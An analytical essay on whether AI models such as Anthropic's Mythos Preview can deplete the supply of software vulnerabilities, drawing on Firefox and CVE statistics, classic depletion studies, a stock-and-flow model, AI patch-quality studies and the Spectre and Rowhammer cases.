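The reviewed findings in the May column were all ones that the model had rated high or critical, whereas the November total covers all severities. The model tended to overrate severity. In May, reviewers confirmed 1,587 of the 1,752 findings as real but agreed that only 1,094 were high or critical. From this, Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings then rated high or critical deserved that rating.

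We also can't use the growth in these totals to measure the effect of better models. The November figures combine results from Mythos Preview with those from similar and weaker Claude models. The number of projects that had received reports rose from 281 to 680, so the total could have kept growing even if Anthropic had found every vulnerability in the earlier projects. And the number of reports depends mainly on the reviewers, whose work Anthropic describes as the bottleneck.

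Anthropic also counts candidates, which don't need human review. It added at least 114 a day on average between the start of the count in November 2025 and late May 2026, and about 91 a day afterwards. This slowdown is not good evidence that flaws were running out, because Anthropic doesn't publish how much computing it spent on the search and, with tens of thousands of candidates waiting for review, had little reason to search faster.

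The results from Anthropic's roughly 50 partners are less detailed. By late May, they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they considered high or critical in severity, an average of about 200 each. Several reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false-positive rate lower than that of human testers. These were first searches with a new tool, mostly in code that outsiders cannot inspect, and the partners didn't publish what they spent.

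Outsiders questioned the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought something was "fishy" about the data because almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and Anthropic wouldn't release the details. An early search of the CVE catalogue by the security company VulnCheck found 75 entries that mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 40 credited Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly credited Glasswing.

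Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism. Its dashboard lists 7,349 hashes, short codes calculated from the details of each finding. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that nobody altered them. By November, its findings also had 230 CVEs and 503 entries in a separate GitHub catalogue. This is good evidence that Anthropic found many real vulnerabilities, but not that they were previously unknown. VulnCheck noticed that some patches were older than Anthropic's reports, and that the company AISLE had found and fixed one OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

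### The AI Cyber Challenge and curl

AI systems were already finding real vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview. In 2025, the AI systems entered in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, found and patched flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted many of the flaws, so Lbath and colleagues treat the competition as a benchmark and give it less weight than results on ordinary software.

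Because the organisers know how many flaws were planted, they can calculate what share each system missed. Nobody can do this for Firefox, because its total number of flaws is unknown. But a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than an accidental one, so a system that finds 80% of the planted flaws has not necessarily found 80% of the accidental ones.

On ordinary software, researchers can measure only how many of a system's reports are correct, and a system can be right in nearly every report while missing most of the flaws. The best systems were already accurate in 2025. Lbath and colleagues report that developers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs from one system in May of that year, and that another system confirmed 97% of the flaws it reported in Android apps in August. The rate for Mythos Preview in 2026 was similar, at 90.6%. Anthropic's targets were different and probably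 harder, but accuracy alone clearly doesn't explain why the totals rose so much.

The curl project, which develops a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, received many vulnerability reports in both 2025 and 2026, but a count alone would miss the improvement in their quality. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, found most AI-written reports invalid in 2025, and only about 5% of all the project's reports that year proved to be real vulnerabilities. By October 2026, he was describing a high volume of high-quality reports.

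Stenberg also found that most of the newer vulnerabilities had low or medium severity. This is compatible with the thousands of high and critical findings that Anthropic announced, because Anthropic searched many projects and prioritized severe flaws, whereas Stenberg sees whatever people send him about one project that researchers have examined closely for years. A project can keep receiving valid reports after most of its serious flaws are gone.

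### The rise in the public catalogue

If better AI is exposing many more flaws across all software, more vulnerabilities should be appearing in the public CVE catalogue. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVEs published from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number almost quadrupled, from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, and the rise held when they compared only the same issuers and kinds of flaw.

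Relatively few entries name an AI system as a finder, though the number grew from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. That growth accounts for about 4% of the total increase. AI's true contribution is probably much larger, since most entries don't name any tool. Lbath and colleagues do not settle how much of the rise is due to AI.

Companies and projects issued 2.8 times as many CVEs for their own software as the year before. Since 2019, their yearly figure had never been more than 1.3 times the previous year's. Outside issuers, such as security researchers and reward programmes, published 1.6 times as many as the year before. Developers have always had access to their own code, so a new and cheaper way of searching it is a plausible explanation for the difference. But a change in how developers use the catalogue, such as Mozilla's new rule, could produce the same pattern.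 Two thirds of the increase came from six issuers, so a few such changes could affect the total considerably.

More people are also searching for vulnerabilities. Among entries that credit a finder, the number of different finders rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups who had never received one before. Some of the catalogue's growth therefore comes from wider use of existing models rather than from the latest model finding flaws that earlier ones couldn't.

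Short-term changes are even harder to interpret. WeLiveSecurity lists 169 CVEs in Microsoft's monthly release for April 2026, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July, so the drop from April to May was not the start of a decline.

### A backlog or continuing growth

These searches are consistent with two different futures. In one, a new tool lets developers find and fix a backlog of old flaws over a year or two, after which discoveries fall to a low level. In the other, each new generation of models makes it possible to find another backlog at least as large as the last.

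Mozilla's leaders expect something like the first. In *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, Jacobs reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, describes AI review as an intensive phase that all software will have to go through. Executives at other companies told Holley they expected to reassign thousands of engineers for months to get through it. He also believes the new tools can cover the full space of bugs that cause vulnerabilities, "as far as we can tell". The qualification matters because a team can't see the flaws its best tool misses.

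The age of the flaws is evidence of a backlog. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the code, severe bugs at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often between July and October 2026 as in 2025, so at least part of the surge comes from the backlog. But we can't predict from this what happens next, because a second backlog of harder-to-find bugs would also consist largely of old ones.

Lbath and colleagues see no sign of exhaustion in the code they could date, and the number of CVEs was still rising in October. This is weaker evidence for continuing growth than it seems, because the catalogue combines thousands of programs. If 100 projects each had a single backlog of 200 flaws that took two months to clear, and ten of them started searching each month, the combined monthly total would stay high for most of a year, even though each project ran out of findable flaws two months after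 it started.

Developers start searching for vulnerabilities with AI at different times because the technology spreads gradually. Lbath and colleagues estimate that publicly available systems matched the accuracy of the first expert-level AI systems after about nine months, and that systems built on models anyone can download matched it after about fourteen. Many developers are therefore probably only now beginning the kind of search that Mozilla started in February.

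If different parties often find the same flaws, the stock of flaws might be limited. Besides the OpenSSL flaw that AISLE and Anthropic both found, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks in autumn 2026. But we don't know how many flaws each party found that the others didn't, and a few duplicates among tens of thousands of reports would be unsurprising even if most flaws remained undiscovered.

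### The comparison that would settle it

Benchmarks come closest to a controlled comparison, because successive models attempt the same tasks, and they show that the models are improving. For example, Ben Asher and colleagues turned to Firefox partly because Claude Opus 4.5 had almost solved CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. But CyberGym only includes vulnerabilities that somebody has already found, so its scores can't measure how many harder ones remain.

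A better test would start with a single version of a large program. Researchers would search it with one model, fix everything the model found, and search the repaired version with the next model on the same budget. They would also run the first model again on the repaired version, to see how many of the next model's finds come from searching longer. If the first model finds 90 more flaws and the next model finds 100, the next model has added little.

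Results from two generations of models would not be enough to show whether a program has hard flaws. In the invented program, 100 runs of the original searcher find 205 flaws, and 100 runs of one that is ten times better find another 673. If the program had no hard flaws, the numbers would be 195 and 574, which are similar. The difference becomes clear only with a third searcher, ten times better again, which finds about 1,273 more flaws in the original program but only 331 more in the one without hard flaws. The public results for Firefox, 22 flaws and then 271, cover only two generations, so they can't distinguish between the two cases.

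The budget should probably be a sum of money, since attackers and defenders both pay for their searches and a newer model may cost more to run. The harness is harder to hold constant because one tuned for an older model may hold back a newer one. It would therefore be sensible to test each model both in a simple common harness and in the best harness available for it.

Researchers would also need to count flaws by independent fixes, have each finding's severity judged by people who don't know which model produced it, and publish the overlap between searches. Planting some flaws, as the AI Cyber Challenge did, would help them estimate what every model missed.

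If researchers test every model on the same version of a program, newer models may also have learned about its flaws in training. Ben Asher and colleagues worried that Opus 4.6 could reproduce old Firefox vulnerabilities partly because its training data included descriptions of them. A model trained in 2027 might likewise "find" a flaw in an April 2026 version of Firefox that it had learned about from a public report of the fix. Researchers would have to exclude flaws that became public before the newer model's training ended, or keep the test program private.

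Mozilla is well placed to run most of this test. It has recorded which model found which bugs, and it says that swapping a new model into its pipeline is trivial. It could take the version of Firefox that contained its April fixes, fix the bugs it has since found in that code, and have Mythos Preview and a newer model search it again with equal budgets.

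## Whether fixing vulnerabilities uses up the supply

If repairs use up the supply of vulnerabilities, people who keep searching the same program should find fewer each year. In 2004 Eric Rescorla looked for such a decline in public records and found no convincing sign of one. Two years later Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found a slow decline in the operating system OpenBSD. Both studies followed the flaws in old versions of software. In a program that is still growing, whether the supply shrinks also depends on how fast new flaws arrive, and AI may speed up both their arrival and the repairs.

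### Rescorla's search for a decline

Rescorla took the data for *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* from ICAT, then the United States government's index of known vulnerabilities. He picked the programs with the most entries and ended up with 1,391 vulnerabilities whose age he could estimate. ICAT didn't record when a flaw had entered the code, so he used the release date of the earliest affected version it listed.

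He compared these records with a standard description of how software becomes more reliable, the Goel-Okumoto model. It assumes that searchers are equally likely to find any of the vulnerabilities that remain, so discoveries become rarer as the stock shrinks:

discoveries per month at time *t* = *Nb* e^(−*bt*).

Here *N* is the number of vulnerabilities at release, and *b* is the fraction of the remaining ones that searchers find each month. We can estimate *N* from the curve only if it falls. For a flat curve, Rescorla described the projected number of vulnerabilities as "effectively infinite". But a finite stock can also produce a flat curve. If a program has 100,000 vulnerabilities and people find 50 a year, the decline will be too small to notice.

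Rescorla followed four operating systems, each with between 39 and 111 known vulnerabilities: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a decline that he considered reliable, and the discoveries in Windows NT were so irregular that he couldn't fit the curve. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

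When Rescorla pooled all the vulnerabilities, discoveries fell with age at a rate that implied half would be found in about 2.8 years. (He gives 2.5 years in one place and three and a half in another.) But pooling exaggerates the decline, because newer programs can't yet have old vulnerabilities. A program released in 2000, for example, couldn't have a five-year-old vulnerability by 2003. Rescorla concluded that the data gave "only very weak support" for depletion and were consistent with none at all. For the most severe flaws alone, the decline was slightly slower.

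The best-fitting curves for FreeBSD and Red Hat fell by half in about two years, but their standard errors were nearly as large as the estimates. With so few vulnerabilities per program, the records were compatible with rapid depletion, slow depletion or none, so they are not evidence that the rate was constant.

Rescorla cared about depletion because publishing a flaw has a cost, since attackers read the announcement and break into computers whose owners haven't installed the fix. Let *C*pub be the harm from those attacks, *C*priv the extra harm if attackers find the flaw first and use it in secret, and *p* the chance that they find it at all. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

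*p*(*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

If the supply of vulnerabilities is endless, the chance that someone else will rediscover a given one is close to zero, and publishing it does more harm than good. With Ozment's rediscovery rate of 7.7%, which is probably too low, secret attacks would have to do about twelve times as much harm as public ones for publishing to be worthwhile.

The computer scientist Edward Felten drew a stronger conclusion from the study in Freedom to Tinker's *An Inexhaustible Supply of Bugs* (2004). By his rule of thumb, commercial software has about one serious security bug per 3,000 lines, or about 10,000 in a program of 30 million lines. He took Rescorla's analysis to suggest that the supply is "practically inexhaustible". If so, he wrote, nobody can make a product more secure after it ships, however many bugs they patch. Felten qualified this with "if true", and Rescorla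 had shown only that he couldn't rule out such a supply.

### The decline in OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter repeated the test with better data. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD between May 1998 and November 2005, a period spanning fifteen versions, and searched the source code's history for the version in which each one first appeared.

Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already in the code when the study began. Code from that time made up a similar share of the final version (at least 61%).

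But reports of vulnerabilities in the original code fell over time, from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven reliability models, one of which fitted the data and had acceptable predictive accuracy. Under that model, the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42.

The same model estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities by the end, which implies that about 42 were left. But the data are better evidence that discoveries were slowing down than of how many vulnerabilities remained. In the standard form of the model, reports become rarer but never stop, so the expected total has no upper limit. Continuing the curve for another seven and a half years gives about 53 more reports, which exceeds the estimate of 42.

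People took 961 days, or about 2.6 years, to report half of the original vulnerabilities known by the end of the study. The median lifetime of all the original vulnerabilities is at least that long, because counting any still undiscovered would raise it.

### Why the two studies disagree

Ozment and Schechter attribute part of the difference to ICAT, whose entries often left out older versions of a program and so made vulnerabilities look younger than they were. But as Rescorla had pointed out, this error should have made a decline easier for him to find, because it makes flaws seem to be found soon after they appear. Better dates make the OpenBSD results more precise, but they don't explain why those results show a decline and Rescorla's don't.

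The length of the records is a better explanation, at least for two of the four systems. OpenBSD's decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. Rescorla had about three years of records for FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0, so he would probably have missed a decline of the same size.

He had nearly seven years of data for Windows NT and Solaris, where the choice of program may matter more. Ozment and Schechter picked OpenBSD because its developers had long made security a priority. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no decline, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. OpenBSD did show a decline, so depletion is possible, but we can't assume it is usual.

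Neither study could measure how hard people were searching. If interest in the old OpenBSD code faded, reports would have fallen even with plenty of vulnerabilities left. Discoveries in Windows NT could have stayed level while the supply shrank if more people searched it every year. AI makes this problem much worse because search effort and ability can now change a great deal within months.

### Old flaws and new ones in the same program

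The decline almost disappears in OpenBSD as a whole. While the first seven versions in the study were current, people reported 55 vulnerabilities in the original code and 18 in newer code. While the last eight were current, they reported 32 in the original code and 35 in newer code. The total fell from 73 to 67, though the second period was slightly longer. Someone who saw only the totals might well have agreed with Felten about the treadmill, even though the original code was getting safer.

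*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and also examined 1,630 vulnerabilities in Firefox from 2011 to 2020. Known vulnerabilities per line of code fell in both programs. The rate in newly added code fluctuated, so developers weren't reliably writing safer code. This suggests the improvement came mostly from removing old flaws.

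However, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, recent versions always appear to have fewer vulnerabilities than they do, because people have had less time to search them. This affected the Firefox results, because the oldest bugs that Mozilla found with AI in 2026 were present throughout the period but missing from the count. Firefox may still have become safer over those years, but it contained more vulnerabilities than were known in 2020.

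### How long vulnerabilities survive

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated the ages of 5,914 CVEs from eleven open-source projects, using the history of the lines that developers changed to fix each one. The paper checked this method against 1,171 cases whose origins others had already traced. The average vulnerability had been in the code for about four years. The average was about two years in Chromium (the basis of Google's Chrome browser), 3.7 in Firefox, 4.7 in the Linux kernel and seven in OpenSSL.

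Shi and colleagues measured shorter median lifetimes, 477 days for OpenBSD and 308 for Firefox. When a fix altered several lines, they counted from the most recent earlier change to any of them, which gives the shortest possible lifetime. Neither study can include vulnerabilities that nobody has found.

Across the eleven projects combined, the average age of the vulnerabilities that developers fixed rose by about 43 days a year. An optimistic explanation is that developers fix flaws faster than they add them, so mostly old ones are left to find. A pessimistic one is that new flaws keep arriving at least as fast as before, and the average rises only because the code is getting older.

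In every period, many of the vulnerabilities discovered were young and a few were very old, and only the average age changed. If the optimistic explanation were right, young vulnerabilities should have become scarce among the discoveries, so Alexopoulos and colleagues consider the pessimistic explanation more likely. This seems reasonable for the eleven projects as a group up to 2020, although the average age in Firefox didn't rise.

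They also tested whether fuzzing had used up the easier flaws in the Linux kernel. If it had, the average age of memory errors should have jumped when fuzzers came into wide use around 2016 and found old errors, then dropped as they began to catch new ones quickly. Neither happened. This may be partly because the fuzzers kept improving. A researcher reported a batch of flaws in the kernel's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019, and a new kind of fuzzer later found more in code that others had already fuzzed extensively.

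### A stock that refills

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, puts old and new flaws into one model. Developers add vulnerabilities to the latent stock, searchers remove some by finding them, and others disappear when developers delete or redesign old code. AI multiplies the rate at which searchers find what is there. If we leave out deleted code and keep the rates constant, the latent stock *U* changes according to

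d*U*/d*t* = *a* − *krU*,

where *a* is the introduction rate, *r* is the baseline discovery rate (the rate per year at which searchers find each vulnerability without AI) and *k* is the speed-up from AI. The stock stops changing when discoveries equal introductions, which happens at *U* = *a*/(*kr*).

Suppose developers add 100 vulnerabilities a year and *r* is 0.1. The stock settles at 1,000, and searchers find 100 a year. Then a new AI model makes the searchers ten times as fast. The table shows what happens next if everything else stays the same.

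| Time | Latent stock | Finds per year | Average age of finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 1,000 | 100 | 10 years |
| Just after it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 years |
| 1 year later | 431 | 431 | 9.4 years |
| 3 years later | 145 | 145 | 5.0 years |
| 5 years later | 106 | 106 | 1.9 years |
| In the long run | 100 | 100 | 1 year |

We should therefore expect a tenfold surge in discoveries when a finite stock starts to shrink quickly. In the long run, searchers find as many vulnerabilities a year as they did at the start, because they can't keep finding more than developers add. By then, the program contains only a tenth as many vulnerabilities as it did at the start. Patching never stops, as Felten's treadmill implies, but the software is much safer than it was.

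That holds against attackers whose ability stays the same. An attacker who gets the same tenfold speed-up searches a tenth of the stock ten times as fast, so they find new vulnerabilities as often as they did before the AI model. The attacker is still worse off, because a secret vulnerability now lasts about one year on average before someone else finds it, instead of ten.

The age of newly found bugs, shown in the last column, may show whether the stock is running down. Searchers find mostly old bugs while they work through the backlog, then mostly recent ones once it is gone. In the second half of 2026, the public catalogue still showed a large increase in severe bugs at least ten years old, so software in general is probably near the top of the table. The average age could fall much sooner in a single project such as Firefox.

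The model also gives a rough estimate for Firefox. A steady stock of vulnerabilities equals the rate at which they are introduced multiplied by their average lifetime. Mozilla fixed about 300 security bugs in 2025. If developers were adding them at the same rate and they lasted 3.7 years on average, Firefox contained about 1,100 vulnerabilities that the methods of the time would eventually have found. Mozilla fixed roughly 550 between February and April 2026.

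The estimate suggests that the supply of flaws that older tools could find was small enough for Mozilla to work through. We can't conclude that half of the whole stock was gone, because AI models also find flaws that older methods would never have found, and because the lifetimes come from CVEs, while Mozilla counts individual bugs.

Faghani's main concern is the backlog of vulnerabilities that have been found but not fixed. Suppose the developers in the example can fix only 300 vulnerabilities a year. The backlog grows to about 400 after a year and a half, and the developers need about four and a half years to clear it. Over that period the latent stock falls as before, but users remain exposed to many flaws that somebody already knows about.

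### When the stock doesn't shrink

The result changes if AI also helps developers write more code. If *a* rises tenfold along with *k*, the stock stays at 1,000 and searchers find 1,000 a year indefinitely. If *a* only doubles, the stock settles at 200. In this model, the stock ends up smaller only if discovery speeds up by a larger factor than introduction.

It also changes if a better model can find flaws that earlier searchers could not. Suppose the program already contained another 5,000 of these, and a new model that finds them as easily as the others arrives three years after the speed-up, when the original stock is down to 145. Discoveries jump from 145 a year to more than 5,000, then fall to about 1,960 a year after one year and 350 after three. Most of the flaws found would be old, whereas a rise in *a* would produce young ones. The formula, with its initial stock of 1,000, covered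 only the flaws that earlier searchers could find. If developers are still adding flaws of the harder kind, discoveries will also settle above 100 a year.

### AI-written code

If AI lets developers write three times as much code and each line is as risky as before, we should expect about three times as many new vulnerabilities, in line with GitHub's data up to 2020. The relationship is weaker for single releases. Across eight versions of OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter found a rank correlation of 0.53 between the number of lines changed and the number of vulnerabilities found within four years. With so few versions, that correlation could easily be due to chance.

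There is less evidence about whether AI-written code is riskier per line. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes a test of 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from DevGPT, a collection of developers' exchanges with ChatGPT. The researchers screened the code with static analysers and confirmed by hand 56 vulnerabilities in 48 of the pieces, or about 2%. This is a minimum, because the analysers will have missed some. The collection dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models, and without a matching sample of human-written code we can't tell whether 2% is high.

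How people work may matter as much as who writes the code. According to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, a vulnerability is typically introduced over at least four separate changes to the code, and developers with a high workload make most of those changes, often during maintenance. If AI multiplies the changes that the same few people have to review, it could raise the rate at which vulnerabilities are introduced, even if each change is as good as before.

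Checks before release reduce the number of new vulnerabilities in published software. Aas (2026), who heads the nonprofit that runs the certificate service Let's Encrypt, advises developers to have an AI model review all new code before they add it to a project. If such reviews caught two thirds of new vulnerabilities, they would cancel out a tripling in the amount of code. They should catch many of the flaws that attackers with the same model could find, but not those that only a better model would find. Aas also warns that automatic reviews can cost more than many open-source developers can afford.

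### Fixes that fail

Developers also use AI to write the fixes, and a bad fix can leave a vulnerability in place or add another. The password-manager company 1Password had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,080 patches for six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source software. *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 53.9% of the patches failed to fix the flaw, added a new one or did both.

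eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* reports that only 26.0% of the patches were clean fixes. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaved, 49.3% left at least one way to exploit it, and 2.2% introduced a new vulnerability. The remaining 2.4% presumably both left the original flaw exploitable and added a new one, which would mean that nearly 5% of the patches created a new vulnerability.

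Patches were cheap to produce. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* puts the average cost of an attempt at $2.11 for ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 for Opus 4.8, including automatic checks. But those figures exclude the work of confirming that a patch fixes the vulnerability, and the success rate varied considerably among the six vulnerabilities.

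*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) summarises criticisms of the study by the security company Trail of Bits. The models were given some instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests, and 1Password used the default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones. Excluding cases where a model seemed to have used the official fix, Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the vulnerability. It acknowledged that this figure greatly overstates the success rate, because a patch can block one exploit and leave others open. All six vulnerabilities were complex, which 1Password had made clear but many news reports left out.

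The true success rate for complex flaws in 1Password's test therefore probably lies somewhere between 26% and 86%. Other tests fall near the middle of that range. Wheeler cites PatchBench, a set of 213 repair tasks in C and C++. The best AI system solved 59% of them, and 67 were not solved by any system. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that in 2025, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly fixed 33 of 63 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge, and that there has been steady progress since then.

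The stock would still shrink if fixes were as poor as those in 1Password's test. Suppose the developers in the example accepted every such patch and never noticed the failures. About 48% of the patches would remove the original vulnerability and nearly 5% would add a new one, so each attempt would remove a net 0.44 vulnerabilities or so. The stock would then settle at about 230 instead of 100, still far below the original 1,000. Bad fixes would make the stock grow without limit only if the average fix added more vulnerabilities than it removed.

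This calculation understates the harm of bad fixes in one respect, because it treats a half-repaired flaw like any other. Aas notes that attackers study published fixes and look for variations on the same flaw. A patch that leaves one route open therefore shows them where to look. He advises developers to search for variations themselves before releasing a fix.

### Single projects and software as a whole

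Aas expects the supply to shrink dramatically in some projects. In July 2026 he guessed that those with enough money and motivation might remove as many as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of the year, and he gave Firefox as an example of a project "cleaning house". He considers the number of vulnerabilities in any program finite for practical purposes, though he doubts that anyone could know when it reached zero or keep it there.

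In the simple model, meeting this forecast by removing 95% of a stock in the ten months from March to December 2026 means finding each vulnerability after 3.3 months on average. Vulnerabilities in Firefox used to last 3.7 years, so the search would have to be about thirteen times as fast. Mozilla's monthly fixes rose by at least that much in April, so the forecast isn't absurd for flaws that current models find easily. But some vulnerabilities are far harder to find than others, and the last few per cent would take much longer than in the model. I expect 95% is too optimistic if it includes flaws that only later models will find.

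For most other software, Aas expects the opposite. Many projects can't pay for a thorough AI search or have nobody to fix what it finds. Some can't get new versions to users quickly, and some maintainers distrust AI. He predicts that such software will become trivial to attack. A few projects are exceptions because their developers chose and tested their designs so carefully that AI models find few vulnerabilities in them.

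Robert Graham of Errata Security had made a similar distinction ten years earlier, arguing that researchers can clean up a single project but not all the world's software. As evidence of progress, he cited the prices paid for secret flaws. Around 2000, he wrote, the US National Security Agency didn't pay for Windows vulnerabilities because they were so easy to find, but by 2016 a way into an iPhone could sell for $1 million. That price is only indirect evidence that vulnerabilities had become scarce, because it also reflects the phone's other protections. Graham thought that finding flaws in random household devices, however, made almost no difference to the total number of flaws.

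Both claims can be true because each project has its own stock and its own rates. Suppose 1,000 projects have 1,000 vulnerabilities each, and ten of those projects use AI to cut their stock to 100 each. The total falls by less than 1%, from 1,000,000 to 991,000. If those ten include the browser and operating system that most people use, those people could still be much safer. But even a well-funded project usually depends on code from smaller ones, and fixing its own code doesn't remove the vulnerabilities in theirs.

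Graham was writing about searches that took skilled people a long time. AI has made such searches much cheaper, so more small projects could follow Firefox, especially if the price of a thorough search keeps falling, as Aas hopes. But someone still has to check each fix and get it to users, and many of these projects have only one or two volunteers.

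## Whether kinds of vulnerability can be eliminated and new kinds appear

Vulnerabilities can be grouped into kinds by the mistake that causes them, such as copying data without checking its length. If somebody discovered a kind that nobody had been looking for, a project that had cleared its backlog would have to start again. But a change of programming language can eliminate a kind of vulnerability from all the code developers write afterwards.

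### Mozilla's argument

Mozilla reasoned roughly as follows:

1. So far, Mythos Preview can find every category and complexity of vulnerability that people can find.
2. It has found no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.
3. Firefox is modular, and its developers designed it so that people can reason about whether it is correct. It is complex, but not arbitrarily complex.
4. The defects are therefore finite, and developers can now find them all.

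If the model matches the best human researchers, that alone helps defenders. Attackers once had an advantage because they could spend months of expert labour on one bug that no automated tool would find. Mozilla argues that this advantage shrinks once a machine can find the same bugs cheaply.

The conclusion that all the defects can be found depends mostly on the claim about modularity. If people can understand each part of a program separately, and the parts interact in limited ways, no flaw should be too complicated for a careful reader. The number of defects would be finite even without modularity, because any unchanged program has finitely many places to repair under a fixed policy.

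The evidence on new kinds of vulnerability is mixed. None of the twelve bug reports that Mozilla published as a sample describes a new kind of flaw. In five, the browser uses memory after releasing it, a mistake programmers have known about for decades. However, one of the twelve flaws had existed for 15 years in the code that displays form captions, and triggering it takes a precise combination of edge cases in distant parts of the browser. Dividing the browser into modules evidently doesn't prevent flaws that depend on several modules at once.

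Following a bug report is also much easier than finding the bug, and Mozilla's engineers had presumably already read the explanations when they judged what an elite researcher could have found.

Mozilla also warns that as AI writes more code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and bugs may become more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Mozilla considers it essential to keep browsers and operating systems comprehensible. If developers fail to do so, the argument will stop applying to Firefox, however good models are at finding today's bugs.

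### From "none seen" to "none exist"

Suppose the 271 bugs that Mythos found for Firefox 150 were a random sample of all the browser's flaws. If 2% of the flaws were of an unknown kind, the chance of seeing none in the sample would be about 0.4%. If 1% were, it would be about 7%. Seeing none would therefore make us fairly confident that unknown kinds made up no more than about 1% of the total.

But the sample isn't random. Mozilla's harness prompts the model to find a bug and build a test case that demonstrates it, and Mozilla judges severity mainly by familiar symptoms, such as a program accessing memory it shouldn't. An unknown kind of flaw may have no such symptom, and if the browser does what its developers intended, there is no failure for the test case to demonstrate. The search could therefore have missed every flaw of an unknown kind, even if there were many.

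The commentators Mozilla was answering predict that future models will discover kinds of vulnerability that no one currently understands. One reason to take this seriously is that AI has begun to solve problems in other fields that experts couldn't. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its technology had taken less than a week to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a mathematical puzzle that people had failed to solve for decades, according to Metz in *Cyber Defence*. A system that can do this might also find attacks that no person has thought of.

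However, the prediction doesn't include how often this would happen. A new kind of flaw also doesn't have to be hard to understand, since the most important past examples were fairly simple once somebody had explained them.

### Spectre and Rowhammer

Researchers announced Spectre in January 2018. When a processor waits for slow memory, it guesses what the program will do next and works ahead. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. Designers considered this safe because the discarded work doesn't change the program's output.

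But the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker can use these traces to read secret data even when a program's checks are correct. Suppose a program checks the length of a caption before reading it. An attacker can train the processor to guess that the check will succeed, then supply a position far beyond the end of the caption. The processor briefly reads a secret byte there and uses its value to choose which part of memory to load next. It then discards the work, but the attacker can time how long each part takes to read, and the fastest one reveals the secret.

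Rowhammer affects memory chips, which store each bit as an electric charge in a cell. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that rapidly reading one row of cells many thousands of times can change bits in neighbouring rows. The next year, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google used this to take control of a computer by changing bits in the tables that determine which memory a program may use. Searching for forbidden operations would not have caught the attack, because a program is allowed to read its own memory repeatedly.

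Processors had been guessing ahead since the 1990s, so Spectre made an enormous number of existing machines vulnerable without anyone changing them. It also affected Firefox. In January 2018, Mozilla made the clock that Firefox offers to websites less precise and turned off a feature that attackers could use to build a more precise one. The accurate clock had been a useful feature, and nobody reading only Firefox's code would have had reason to call it a flaw. The clearest problem with Mozilla's argument is that a modular design helps people understand Firefox but not the processor it runs on.

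As of early November 2026, no AI system appears to have discovered a comparable new kind of vulnerability. The AI-discovered vulnerabilities that companies have described in detail belong to familiar kinds, even when the AI found them in ingenious ways.

This is only weak evidence about the future. Models as capable as Mythos had existed for less than a year, whereas processors guessed ahead for more than twenty years before anyone announced Spectre. Companies also keep such discoveries secret while they prepare defences. That took about seven months for Spectre, so a discovery from the summer of 2026 might not be public yet. The largest AI searches have also examined software, where neither Spectre nor Rowhammer would have been visible.

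### Languages that exclude memory errors

C and C++ let a program write outside the memory it has set aside. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin normally don't. In ordinary Rust, the photograph routine would stop before writing an overlong caption past the end of its space. The browser might still crash, but the attacker couldn't alter the neighbouring memory. Rust's compiler also rejects ordinary code that could use memory after releasing it.

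These languages don't prevent logic errors, such as showing a record to the wrong person or trusting the wrong website. Rust also lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for some of the checks themselves, which is sometimes necessary to control hardware. About 4% of the Rust code in Android is in such blocks.

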